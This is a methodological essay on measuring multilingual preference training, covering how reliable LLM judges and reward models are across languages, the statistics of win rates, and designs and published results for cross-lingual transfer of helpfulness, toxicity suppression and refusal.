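Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four prompted judges and four reward models the same pairs of answers in 23 languages. Each pair has a known better answer. The table gives the percentage of chat pairs on which the evaluator scored the better answer at least as high as the other:

| Language | Qwen 2.5 72B (judge) | Llama 3.1 70B (judge) | BTRM-Qwen (reward model) | Skywork-Llama (reward model) | URM-Llama (reward model) |
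|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.0 | 87.6 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Italian | 93.6 | 85.4 | 98 | 97 | 89 |
| Chinese | 89.4 | 85.0 | 90 | 91 | 86 |
| Korean | 90.1 | 79.0 | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| Hindi | 91.4 | 85.1 | 93 | 83 | 88 |
| Persian | 89.9 | 86.7 | 96 | 88 | 78 |
| Hebrew | 87.1 | 77.2 | 97 | 74 | 56 |

Zhou and colleagues describe accuracy as uniformly high across languages. That is a fair description of BTRM-Qwen but not of URM-Llama, which did little better than chance in Hebrew. The reward models' figures are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 pairs per language and a standard error of roughly 3 points, so small gaps in the last three columns mean little. The scoring rule also raises the prompted judges' accuracy somewhat, because they give whole marks from 1 to 5 and a tie, such as 4 for both answers, counts as correct.

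Even an accurate judge's scores may not be comparable between languages. The four prompted judges gave the same content an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian, and they generally gave higher scores in languages with less text online. With one cut-off for all languages, Skywork-Llama accepted 23% of English answers in a safety test and 67% of Ukrainian ones. Adjusting the scores separately for each language closed about 61% of such gaps on average. The problem affects average scores and the share of answers above a fixed score, but win rates largely avoid it because they compare two answers in the same language.

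The same caution applies to classifiers. Nogara and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that Perspective API overestimates the toxicity of German text. German scores from before and after training share that bias, so comparing them is safer than comparing German scores with English ones.

### Consistency between languages and agreement with speakers

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average over five judges and 25 languages was about 0.3. GPT-4o scored highest, with 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts on one dataset and 0.32 for grades on another.

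Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that their safety classifiers gave identical labels to over 90% of prompts, but they had designed the prompts to be unsafe. If two classifiers each called 90% of prompts unsafe at random, they would agree on 82%. Agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44.

As in English, a consistent judge can still be wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge was most consistent across languages on MMLU-ProX, with a kappa of 0.55, but its accuracy there was only 56%. On a story-completion test, its kappa was 0.24 and its accuracy was 74%. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a third model to settle disagreements between two classifiers. This method has a similar limit, because all three may make the same error.

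Agreement between model judges and people varies by task and language. *Challenges and Recommendations* describes a 2024 study of Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, in which the average kappa between people and GPT-4 was 0.49 for choosing between two answers and 0.31 for rating single answers. Agreement on choices was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges typically matched annotators on more than 85% of answers in most languages, but on fewer in Igbo. Those judges only had to tell compliance from refusal, which is easier than choosing the more helpful of two answers.

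*M-GATE* (2026) provides the best counter-evidence. On 300 items, the average mark of three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average mark of three people, and the correlation was no weaker in low-resource languages. The paper describes this as at least as good as agreement among the people, whose marks had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.71. But the two figures aren't comparable, because averaging three raters' marks reduces noise. Given a pairwise correlation of 0.71, the average mark of a second panel of three people would be expected to correlate at about 0.88 with that of the first. The judges were therefore useful, but probably worse than another human panel.

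These results concern different judges, tasks and languages, so none of them shows that a judge will be reliable in a new experiment, and neither does the judge's record in English. *Challenges and Recommendations* reports that 23 of the 33 papers it covers compared their judge with human judgments or known labels, but some did so only in English. In one of the 33, by Cruz Blandón and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most accurate judge in English, but Qwen2.5 was slightly better in the other European languages.

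To check the judge, two speakers of each language can compare 200 pairs of answers from the models under test. If the judge agrees with them on 85% of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 points either side. The speakers' agreement with each other shows how much better any judge could do. The paper should also describe the speakers, since dialect or region can affect their choices. When no speakers are available, published accuracies are a weaker substitute. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, reports how its reward model and judge scored on the translated benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used.

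### How judge errors shrink a win rate

If a judge picks the better answer with probability $q$, whichever model wrote it, then

$$\text{measured win rate}=50\%+(2q-1)\,(\text{true win rate}-50\%)$$

If a judge is right 85% of the time in one language and 70% of the time in another, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 57% in the first and 54% in the second. Training would seem to help less in the second language even if it helped equally in both. To detect the smaller gain with the same power, the experimenter would need about three times as many prompts.

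An accuracy of 85% is realistic for a good evaluator. The best model in *mR3* (2025), a study of multilingual reward models, averaged 85.04% on four sets of preference pairs. Answers from two versions of one model are usually more alike than a benchmark's good and bad examples, so accuracy in a real experiment may be lower. The formula also assumes that errors are random, but a judge that favours long answers in Bengali could move the win rate in either direction.

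### Intervals for one language and for the average

With 200 prompts and a win rate near 50%, one language has a standard error of $50/\sqrt{200}$, or about 3.5 points. For the average of $L$ languages that use translations of the same prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{average}}=\frac{\text{SE}_{\text{one}}}{\sqrt{L}}\,\sqrt{1+(L-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of one prompt in two languages. If $\rho$ is zero, the average of 23 languages has a standard error of 0.7 points. But a request that the new model handles well in French is probably one that it also handles well in Spanish. With a correlation of just 0.2, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the 4,600 verdicts are worth about 850 independent ones. Adding more languages could never bring it below 1.6 points, because the test would still contain only 200 requests.

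The bootstrap has to draw a prompt together with all its translations. If `wins` holds one row per prompt and one column per language, a few lines give both kinds of interval:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(7)
n = len(wins)                                   # 200 prompts, 23 columns
by_language = np.array([wins[rng.integers(0, n, n)].mean(axis=0)
                        for _ in range(10_000)])
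each = np.percentile(by_language, [2.5, 97.5], axis=0)
average = np.percentile(by_language.mean(axis=1), [2.5, 97.5])
```

Two recent studies keep all the language versions of an item together when resampling. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) does this with 27 versions of each item, and warns that resampling them separately would understate the uncertainty. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) resamples whole conversations, each with its ten language versions, 10,000 times. It notes that its intervals leave out the variation from generating new answers.

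If each language had its own 200 unrelated prompts, the average would have the smaller standard error of 0.7 points. Shared prompts are better for comparing languages because, with a correlation of 0.2, they reduce the standard error of the difference between two languages from 5.0 points to 4.5.

### When languages count as a sample

The intervals above describe 23 particular languages. To generalise to other languages, we have to treat those 23 as a sample. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) evaluated four models on XQuAD, a question-answering test. Each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across languages. Within a language, generating new answers and resampling the questions together added only about 1 point.

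Part of the variation between languages cancels when two models find the same languages hard, so the useful quantity is how much the gap between the models varies. These are the leads, in points, for two comparisons in six of the languages:

| | Arabic | Chinese | English | German | Greek | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarus-7B over TowerInstruct-7B | +8.8 | −4.0 | +5.2 | −6.4 | +16.5 | +20.4 |
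| Aya Expanse 8B over Clarus-7B | +24.3 | +22.8 | +33.3 | +32.2 | +20.8 | +26.8 |

Clarus leads TowerInstruct by an average of 6.7 points across the six languages. The 95% confidence interval for those languages is about 5.7 to 7.8 points if errors are independent across languages. If the six are treated as a sample of all languages, a t interval runs from −4.5 to 18 points. Aya leads Clarus by an average of 26.7 points, with a t interval of 21 to 32.

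However, researchers choose languages that have test data rather than drawing them at random, and closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese provide partly overlapping evidence. The wider interval is therefore still too narrow for a language unlike any tested. Naming the tested languages in the claim is usually safer than generalising from them.

### When the average hides a loss

Lee and colleagues trained models on translated preference pairs together with the English originals, and compared each with a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. On a translated version of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, Llama-3-8B had these win rates:

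| Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 36.9 | 54.1 |
| CRPO | 62.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 | 63.5 |

CRPO, the paper's own method, ranks the chosen and rejected answers in both languages together. The average for DPO suggests a modest improvement, but in Bengali the DPO model lost nearly two thirds of the time. Its win rate there is more than seven standard errors below 50%. Answers in the wrong language could explain this, because the judge penalised them. Random judging errors can't, since they pull win rates towards 50%. The Swahili figure is only 1.7 standard errors below 50% and might be due to chance.

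### False alarms in 23 tests

Testing each language separately can make some appear to have got worse by chance. If training changed nothing in any language, 23 tests at the 5% level would still flag 1.15 languages on average, about half of them as worse. If the results were independent across languages, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 69%. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur together. With 200 prompts per language and no true change, the lowest of the 23 win rates would typically be about 43 or 44%, so a lowest rate in that range is by itself little evidence of a decline.

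The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.22%. The test then flags a language only if its score is below about 39%, compared with 43% without the correction. It would miss many real declines, so finding that no language got significantly worse is only weak evidence that none did. As with a search over many losses, the remedy is to retest the languages that appear worse, here on new prompts.

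### The cost of reporting by language

The main expense is paying people to judge the answers. If a comparison takes three minutes, two speakers who each judge 200 pairs need 20 hours per language, or 440 hours for the 22 languages other than English. At $28 an hour, the low end of what Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid, that is about $12,300. Most teams can afford the 4,600 automatic verdicts, and printing 23 win rates costs nothing more once the automatic judge has compared the answers.

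Testing fewer languages answers much of the objection. Checking the judge in five languages would take 100 hours and cost $2,800 at the same rate. The estimates also become more precise if there are enough prompts. With 920 prompts in each of five languages, the total is still 4,600 verdicts, but the standard error falls to 1.6 points for one language and, at a correlation of 0.2 between languages, to 1.0 for the average. With Bonferroni's correction for five tests, a win rate below about 46% in any one language would be flagged as a loss.

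The researchers have to name the five languages before they see any results, for example in a dated public file, because otherwise they could report only the five with the best results out of 23. The set should include at least one language in which the starting model is weak. DPO would have looked much better in Lee and colleagues' results if the study had covered only Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. Scores in other languages can go in an appendix, marked as unchecked by speakers, where they may help researchers choose which language to test next.

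## Testing whether English-only training changes behaviour in other languages

Cross-lingual transfer is a change in behaviour in one language caused by training in another. To measure it, experimenters have to compare models that differ only in their preference data. A trained model's Korean score alone doesn't show what its English preference pairs contributed. The starting model may have been just as good, and the same number of Korean pairs might have helped more.

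### The equal-budget design

The comparison needs three kinds of model:

1. the starting model, with no preference training
2. the same model after training on $N$ English pairs
3. the same model after training on $N$ pairs divided among several languages

Researchers repeat both the English-only and the multilingual training with several random seeds and give every model the same test prompts. The prompts are in English, the other languages in the multilingual data, and some languages that appear in neither training dataset.

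The English-only models' average score in Korean, minus the starting model's score, is the effect of English training in Korean. The multilingual models' average minus the English-only average is the effect of replacing some English pairs with pairs in other languages. For test languages that appear in neither set of pairs, the two differences can be read together:

| English-only training against no training | Multilingual against English-only training | Interpretation |
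|---|---|---|
| Better | About the same | English pairs were enough |
| Better | Better | English pairs helped, and mixed pairs helped more |
| About the same | Better | The gain needed pairs in several languages |
| Worse | Better, the same or worse | English-only training did harm |

"About the same" needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter.

The English-only and multilingual runs need the same total number of pairs because more data may help in any language. If the multilingual run used all the English pairs and added the same number in each of four other languages, it would have five times the data, and a gain could come from the quantity alone. Such a run is useful for deciding whether to collect more pairs, but not for determining whether their language matters.

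Datasets with the same number of pairs can contain different numbers of prompts. For example, 50,000 pairs in five languages could contain 50,000 different prompts or 10,000 prompts that each appear in all five languages. To use the same prompts in the English-only and multilingual runs, an experimenter can start from $N$ English pairs, assign each one a language at random and translate it for the multilingual run only. The two runs will still differ in their number of tokens. Pokharel and colleagues argue that this matters for DPO because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages, which changes its log-probability and so the strength of the training signal.

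In studies of transfer, a language is "unseen" if the preference pairs don't include it, though the model has usually been trained on it in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. A gain in an unseen language therefore shows that preferences can carry over to a language the model can already write, but it is little evidence about transfer to a language the model can barely write.

Five seeds for each kind of training means ten runs. If run averages have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as they did for DPO on GSM8K, ten runs would be enough to detect a 4.4-point difference 80% of the time. Dang and colleagues report that a single run of their 8-billion-parameter model could take five days on eight H100 GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. Ten such runs would cost about $29,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, so most teams would need a smaller model, fewer preference pairs or LoRA.

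### Helpful answers in 23 languages

Dang and colleagues' 2024 experiment came close to this design. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had no preference training, and trained it separately on three sets of 50,000 preference pairs: one in English, one in five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) and one in all 23 of the model's languages.

They trained models on each set with DPO and with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method. For every prompt, RLOO samples two answers from the model being trained, scores them with a reward model, and makes the higher-scoring answer more probable and the other less probable. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 200 prompts per language.

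The paper's headline result is that the win rate on unseen languages was 46.3% after English-only training and 54.9% after training on five languages. Both figures come from RLOO. With DPO, the win rate hardly changed:

| Method | Training data | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Wins minus losses | Win rate with ties as half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English | 42.9 | 40.9 | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| DPO | Five languages | 43.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 51.9 |
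| RLOO | English | 46.3 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 53.7 |
| RLOO | Five languages | 54.9 | 35.5 | 19.4 | 59.7 |

(The third row doesn't quite add up. The paper's averages over all 23 languages imply a loss rate of about 38.9%, so the lead of 7.3 is probably right.)

Three of the four win rates are below 50%, but every model won more often than it lost, because the judge could declare a tie. The English-only DPO model won 42.9% of its comparisons and tied 16%, which put it 2.0 points ahead. That lead isn't clear evidence of improvement. A lead measured on 200 prompts in one language has a standard error of about 6.5 points. For the average of 22 languages, the standard error is 1.4 points if the languages give independent results and 3.1 if a prompt's results in two languages have a correlation of 0.2. DPO's lead is not significant in either case. RLOO's lead of 7.3 points is 2.3 standard errors even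 with the correlation, so English-only RLOO probably improved the answers in other languages, at least by the judge's standards.

The English-only RLOO win rate is an average over 22 unseen languages, and the five-language rate is an average over 18. This difference in coverage can't explain the gap between the two rates, because the English-only model would have had to win only 8% of comparisons in Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese to have won 54.9% in the other 18 languages. But it could easily account for DPO's change from 42.9% to 43.3%.

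DPO's win rate over the 23 languages rose from 43.3% to 47.0% when the data covered all 23 and the total stayed at 50,000 pairs. Losses fell from 40.6% to 37.1%, so the gain is 3.6 points if ties count as half a win. The standard error from the choice of prompts and from generation is about 1.6 points if pairing reduces it as much as it usually does, which would make the difference between these two models significant. But Dang and colleagues report no training seeds or confidence intervals, and each figure appears to describe a single run. If runs varied with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the total standard error would be about 3.5 points, roughly as large as the gain.

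RLOO's results are more convincing. All three of its multilingual runs, including one on 230,000 pairs, won between 53.4% and 54.4% of comparisons over the 23 languages, compared with 46.4% for the English-only run. It is unlikely that all three were lucky. But the comparison still depends on one English-only run, which may have been unlucky, so repeating that run with new seeds would be the most useful follow-up.

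Ties also affect the apparent benefit of more data. When Dang and colleagues increased the 23-language set from 50,000 to 230,000 pairs, DPO's win rate rose by 3.2 points, from 47.0% to 50.2%. Its loss rate also rose, by 1.9 points, because the judge declared fewer ties, so the gap between its win and loss rates grew by only 1.3 points.

### Does the advantage of multilingual pairs hold on another task?

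Dang and colleagues also tested summarisation in 15 of the languages. The table gives wins minus losses against the starting model:

| Training data | DPO, open-ended prompts | DPO, summaries | RLOO, open-ended prompts | RLOO, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.7 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 22.2 |
| Five languages | 4.7 | 7.1 | 18.6 | 34.9 |
| 23 languages | 9.9 | 12.1 | 16.0 | 45.4 |

With RLOO, training on multilingual pairs worked better than English-only training on both tasks. With DPO, training on 23 languages beat English-only training by 1.2 points on summaries, but training on five languages did worse than English-only training. Support for the claim that DPO needs multilingual pairs therefore comes mainly from the open-ended prompts.

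Length may explain part of DPO's lead on summaries. The best DPO model's summaries averaged 234 tokens, compared with 138 for the starting model and 171 for the best RLOO model. If GPT-4 Turbo favours longer answers, training could raise the win rate in every language just by making answers longer. Length would then have transferred across languages without any gain in quality.

Some of the advantage of multilingual data may also come from how Dang and colleagues made the pairs. Only the non-English pairs contained machine translations, usually as the rejected answer, so the model could learn to avoid translated-sounding text only in the multilingual runs.

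### Toxic text in 17 languages

English-only DPO had a far larger effect on toxic text. Li and colleagues trained six models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. They tested the models in 17 languages on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, sampling 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over five training seeds.

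The fall of 43 points is about twenty times the standard deviation of DPO runs on GSM8K, so variation between seeds is not a plausible explanation. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell by 92%, from 46.8% to 3.9%, but these percentages depend on taking 25 samples per prompt. If every prompt carried the same risk, they would mean that the share of single continuations that were toxic fell from about 2.5% to 0.16%. The average toxicity score, which doesn't depend on the number of samples, fell by 77%, from 0.121 to 0.028.

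The effect was weaker in the larger models. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, so a lower value usually means more fluent writing. The last column shows diversity, measured as the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Model | What the training changed | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 (%) | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
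| mGPT, 1.3B | All weights | 46.8 → 3.9 | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.83 → 0.81 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | All weights | 45.6 → 6.3 | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | QLoRA adapters | 49.2 → 14.5 | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Llama 2, 7B | QLoRA adapters | 55.5 → 21.4 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3, 8B | QLoRA adapters | 64.2 → 20.1 | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Aya 23, 8B | QLoRA adapters | 56.8 → 23.2 | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.78 → 0.66 |

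The training method explains at least part of this difference, and size may not be the reason for it. Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the two small models. For the others, they used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen model in compressed form, and trained less than 2% of the parameters. When they also used QLoRA on the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, with the same settings as the full training, the model remained more toxic than after full training.

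Perplexity rose by 13 to 37%, but the writing didn't necessarily get worse. About 40% of the prompts contain toxic words, and a polite continuation of a hateful sentence is less predictable than a hateful one. Li and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further and increased perplexity more, so the size of the transfer depends partly on how much fluency the experimenter is willing to lose. Diversity fell clearly in the two Llama models and Aya, but not in either BLOOM model.

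### Why English training could suppress toxic text elsewhere

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation inside mGPT. Much of a language model consists of MLP layers, each of which adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons:

$$\text{output}=\sum_j f(k_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

$x$ is the list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, which determines what the neuron responds to, and a value vector $v_j$, which makes certain next words more probable. The function $f$ lets positive numbers through and nearly blocks negative ones. A neuron therefore has a strong effect only when the text matches its key.

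The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from non-toxic English comments and picked the 100 value vectors that most resembled the pattern it had learned. Thirty-six of the corresponding neurons were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Many of their value vectors promoted words on one subject in several languages. One raised the probability of words for "woman" and "girl" in English, Spanish, German and Russian. The 36 neurons were also active on toxic prompts in many of the other languages.

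To test whether these neurons caused toxic text, Li and colleagues manually lowered their activity in the model without DPO training. Changing 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English-only DPO also lowered the same neurons' average activity in all the languages. This is good evidence that the languages share some of the mechanisms that produce toxic text, but it doesn't show that DPO works only through these neurons. Li and colleagues also did this analysis mainly on mGPT.

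If transfer depends on shared representations, it should be stronger for languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by sentence retrieval. They took 200 prompts with translations and, for each foreign-language prompt, found the English prompt with the most similar internal representation. Retrieval accuracy is the share of foreign-language prompts for which this match was the correct translation.

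In mGPT, retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in the toxicity of the worst continuation. The correlations for three other models ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had high accuracy and large falls in toxicity, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls.

With so few languages, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. Even that is probably too narrow, because related languages aren't independent evidence. Languages with high retrieval accuracy also tend to have more pretraining text and to share an alphabet with English, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these matters. Retrieval accuracy is still an easy way to choose test languages, since measuring it takes only translated sentences and no preference training. A test that includes languages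 with low retrieval accuracy is more likely to reveal where transfer fails.

### Why these results don't conflict

Aya 23 8B appears in both studies. English-only DPO cut its chance of a toxic continuation from 56.8% to 23.2% across 17 languages, but gave it a lead of only 2.0 points on ordinary requests in languages other than English. The studies used different preference pairs, settings and numbers of trainable weights, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But since both tested the same model, its ability in other languages is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ.

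A more likely reason is that a model can avoid toxic text by suppressing words it would otherwise have produced, since any harmless continuation counts as a success, but it has to produce better Turkish to give a more helpful answer in Turkish. That means getting the facts, tone and vocabulary right. English pairs might teach it to structure an answer well or address every part of a question, but they contain no examples of good Turkish.

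The measurements also differ. Li and colleagues chose prompts that often provoked toxic text, which left a lot of room for improvement. Dang and colleagues compared a good multilingual model before and after training, so even a useful change might produce only a small lead over the original.

Results on other tasks are also mixed. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work found that preference training on mostly English data worsened question answering in other languages, but that English reward models improved summarisation in other languages. This fits Dang and colleagues' finding that English-only training gave larger leads on summaries than on open-ended prompts.

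Refusing harmful requests differs from suppressing toxic text because the model has to recognise what is wrong with a request and decline it. The studies that Li and colleagues cite found that refusal transfers from English less well than toxicity suppression does. Researchers who show transfer for one behaviour therefore can't assume it for another.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence is mixed on whether English-only training teaches refusal as well as multilingual training does. Krasnodębska and colleagues took 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably and used DPO to train them to refuse again. They tested the models with 1,400 prompts in each of 12 European languages. In the larger model, the average share of harmful answers fell from 68% to 5.1% after English-only training and to 0.5% after training on all 12 languages. In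 the smaller model, it fell from 59% to 2.5% after English-only training and to 3.5% after training on all 12.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough, and write that the balanced 12-language data gave the lowest rates at both model sizes. Their averages support the claim about rates only for the larger model. The balanced set also had twelve times as much data (34,668 pairs against 2,889 in English), which could explain its advantage at 70 billion parameters. The original Llama models had already learned to refuse, and restoring a behaviour may be easier than teaching it for the first time. English-only training could therefore look more effective here than it would for a model that had never learned to refuse.

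The same researchers ran a fairer comparison with 8-billion-parameter models, training each on 2,889 pairs in a single language. English was the most effective training language. On the other 11 languages, the average share of harmful answers was 2.7% after training in English and 22% after training in Latvian. Training on the same number of pairs in another language is therefore not always better than training in English, particularly if the starting model knows that language poorly.

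English-only training also reduced the smaller model's share of answers in the language of the prompt by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English to a Slovak request counts as safe, so the safety score alone would not show this side effect. The larger model kept replying in the right language almost every time. The tables for both kinds of result give one figure per condition and no spread between training seeds.

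In mathematics, preference training in several languages has improved results in others. Zhang, Liang and colleagues took 4,500 English questions, translated them into Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, and built preference pairs in all five languages. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on these pairs and tested it on ten languages. With a version of their method that used the known correct answers, average accuracy rose by 8.0 points in the five training languages and by 6.1 points in the five unseen ones:

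| Unseen language | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 49.2 | 58.8 | 9.6 |
| Bengali | 44.0 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Swahili | 51.2 | 58.4 | 7.2 |
| German | 63.2 | 68.8 | 5.6 |
| Thai | 58.8 | 59.2 | 0.4 |

The figures suggest that the test has 250 questions per language, which would give each score a standard error of about 3 points. The average gain is therefore probably real for this trained model, but the order of the languages is uncertain. German gained less than Japanese, Bengali or Swahili, so similarity to English doesn't predict these results well. However, German also started with the highest score and had less room to improve, so this result is compatible with the retrieval findings.

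Some of the gain may not come from preferences. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised the unseen average by 3.4 points, more than half the preference method's gain. The comparison also measures transfer from five languages together, so we can't tell from it how much English alone would have achieved.

Including a language in the training data doesn't guarantee a gain either. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on data that included English and Bengali pairs, it lost most comparisons in Bengali to its fine-tuned baseline. The two other models they trained did worse still:

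| Starting model | Win rate in Swahili (%) | Win rate in Bengali (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 24.6 |

On 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so five of the six results are clear losses for the trained models. All three models did better than 50% in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. Without the fine-tuned model as a baseline, a researcher might have called DPO a success in all five languages simply because the data covered them. Two more runs, one on the English pairs alone and one on the Bengali pairs alone, would show which half of the data caused the losses.

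Any of these effects can be hard to detect with a small test. Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 translation pairs, 100 for each of eight languages, and compared summaries of 50 articles in each of three unseen languages. A win rate from 50 articles has a standard error of about 7 points, so a ten-point improvement in one language could easily go unnoticed. They also used M-IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer follows instructions about its form. This avoids differences in judge reliability between languages, but it covers only a narrow part of what people want from an answer.

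These recent studies all started with models from 2024 or earlier. Their results show that transfer varies by behaviour, language and model, but we can't use them to reliably estimate how much transfer occurs in models from late 2026.

### What an English-only experiment supports

English-only data can mean two things, that the training pairs are in English or that the test prompts are as well. The claim depends on both:

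| Training pairs | Test | Claim that the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | The method improved this model's answers to English prompts of this kind |
| English | English and Korean, with the starting model as a baseline | English training changed this behaviour in Korean, by the measured amount |
| English in one set of runs, mixed languages in another, with equal totals | English and Korean, with the starting model as a baseline | Mixed pairs changed this behaviour in Korean more or less than English pairs did |

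Unless the researchers repeated the training with several seeds, each claim is only about particular trained models.

A test in English can't show which method would be better in other languages. When Dang and colleagues compared their two English-only models directly, DPO won 46.5% of the comparisons in English and RLOO won 37.5%. Averaged over all 23 languages, RLOO led by 44.2% to 40.3%. Neither lead is significant, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if DPO's gains were more specific to English. A paper that tested only in English would have ranked DPO first, with no sign that the ranking might differ in other languages.

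Testing only in English cannot rule out harm in other languages. After English-only training, Krasnodębska and colleagues' smaller model answered English prompts in English almost every time, but it increasingly answered Slovak and German prompts in the wrong language. Checking for this requires a few hundred prompts in other languages and a language detector, but no judge.

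## Writing up an experiment so that others can compare with it

Two teams can run equally careful experiments and still be unable to compare them because one paper omits the tie rule or the judge's version. Keeping a full record takes little effort while the experiment is running, but some details cannot be recovered afterwards.

### The minimum record

| Item | What to give | What a reader can't work out without it |
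|---|---|---|
| Models and data | Exact versions, the number of pairs after filtering, the chat template | Whether two papers started from the same model and pairs |
| Languages | The number of training pairs and test prompts in each | Which languages the result is about |
| Training settings | The values used and how many each method tried | Whether the baseline had a fair chance |
| Seeds | Training, sampling, judge-order and bootstrap seeds, listed separately | Which kinds of chance the reported spread includes |
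| Generations per prompt | The number, and how they form one score | Whether 2,000 scores come from 2,000 prompts or from 500 |
| Decoding | Temperature, maximum length, stop strings | Whether a gap comes from training or from sampling |
| Software and hardware | Versions, batch size, number format, GPU | Whether a small mismatch is rounding or a bug |
| Judge | Dated version, full prompt, order of the answers | Whether a later score is on the same scale |
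| Ties | The rule, with separate counts of wins, ties and losses | Whether a 48% win rate is a lead or a deficit |
| Interval | The resampling unit and the number of resamples | What the interval is an interval for |
| Tests | Every comparison made, and any correction | How easily luck could have produced the best p-value |
| Scores | One row per answer, with its prompt, model, seed and verdict | The paired difference from any other model |

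Afrin and Shihab publish a similar list with a reason for each entry, and point out that a list of fields does not replace the values.

Miller suggests printing the number of prompts beside each score and the standard error in brackets below it. If the prompts come in groups, the table should also give the number of groups. For a comparison of two models, he recommends adding the difference between their scores, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the scores. A reader who has only the two separate standard errors can use the correlation to calculate the paired standard error.

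The per-prompt scores are the most useful item, because most later analyses can start from them. Afrin and Shihab had kept only summaries of an older experiment with panels of one to four judges. Without scores for each prompt, they had to run a new experiment to make a paired comparison between panel sizes.

### How software settings changed a RewardBench score

RewardBench tests reward models by counting how often they score the chosen answer of a preference pair above the rejected one. A user ran it on one reward model and one dataset, changing only the batch size. The model's scores matched 42.9% of the labels at a batch size of one, 47.6% at two and 48.0% at three. The test had 985 pairs, so the result changed for at least 50 of them between batch sizes of one and three.

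Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, written by one of the tool's developers, traces variation in scores to several causes. Software pads short texts with filler so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the model reads its score at an end-of-text marker. Shortening a long text sometimes cut off this marker, so the model could read the score in the wrong place. The user had also chosen the wrong chat template, so the markers around each message were not the ones the model expected. Rounding added further variation.

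The developers turned off the shortening, moved the padding to the left and ran the test again:

| Set-up | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes, wrong template | 43.1% | 47.7% | – |
| After the changes, wrong template | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| After the changes, right template | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| A stronger reward model, after the changes | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

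Most of the variation disappeared. The wrong template gave slightly higher scores than the right one, so a higher score isn't evidence of correct settings.

The published figures don't support the suggestion in Interconnects that noise should affect a reward model less if the model separates chosen from rejected answers by a wider average margin. The stronger model had an average margin of 2.64 and its accuracy varied by 1.1 points, while an older model had a margin of 0.82 and its accuracy varied by 1.0 points. The number of pairs with nearly equal scores probably matters more than the average margin.

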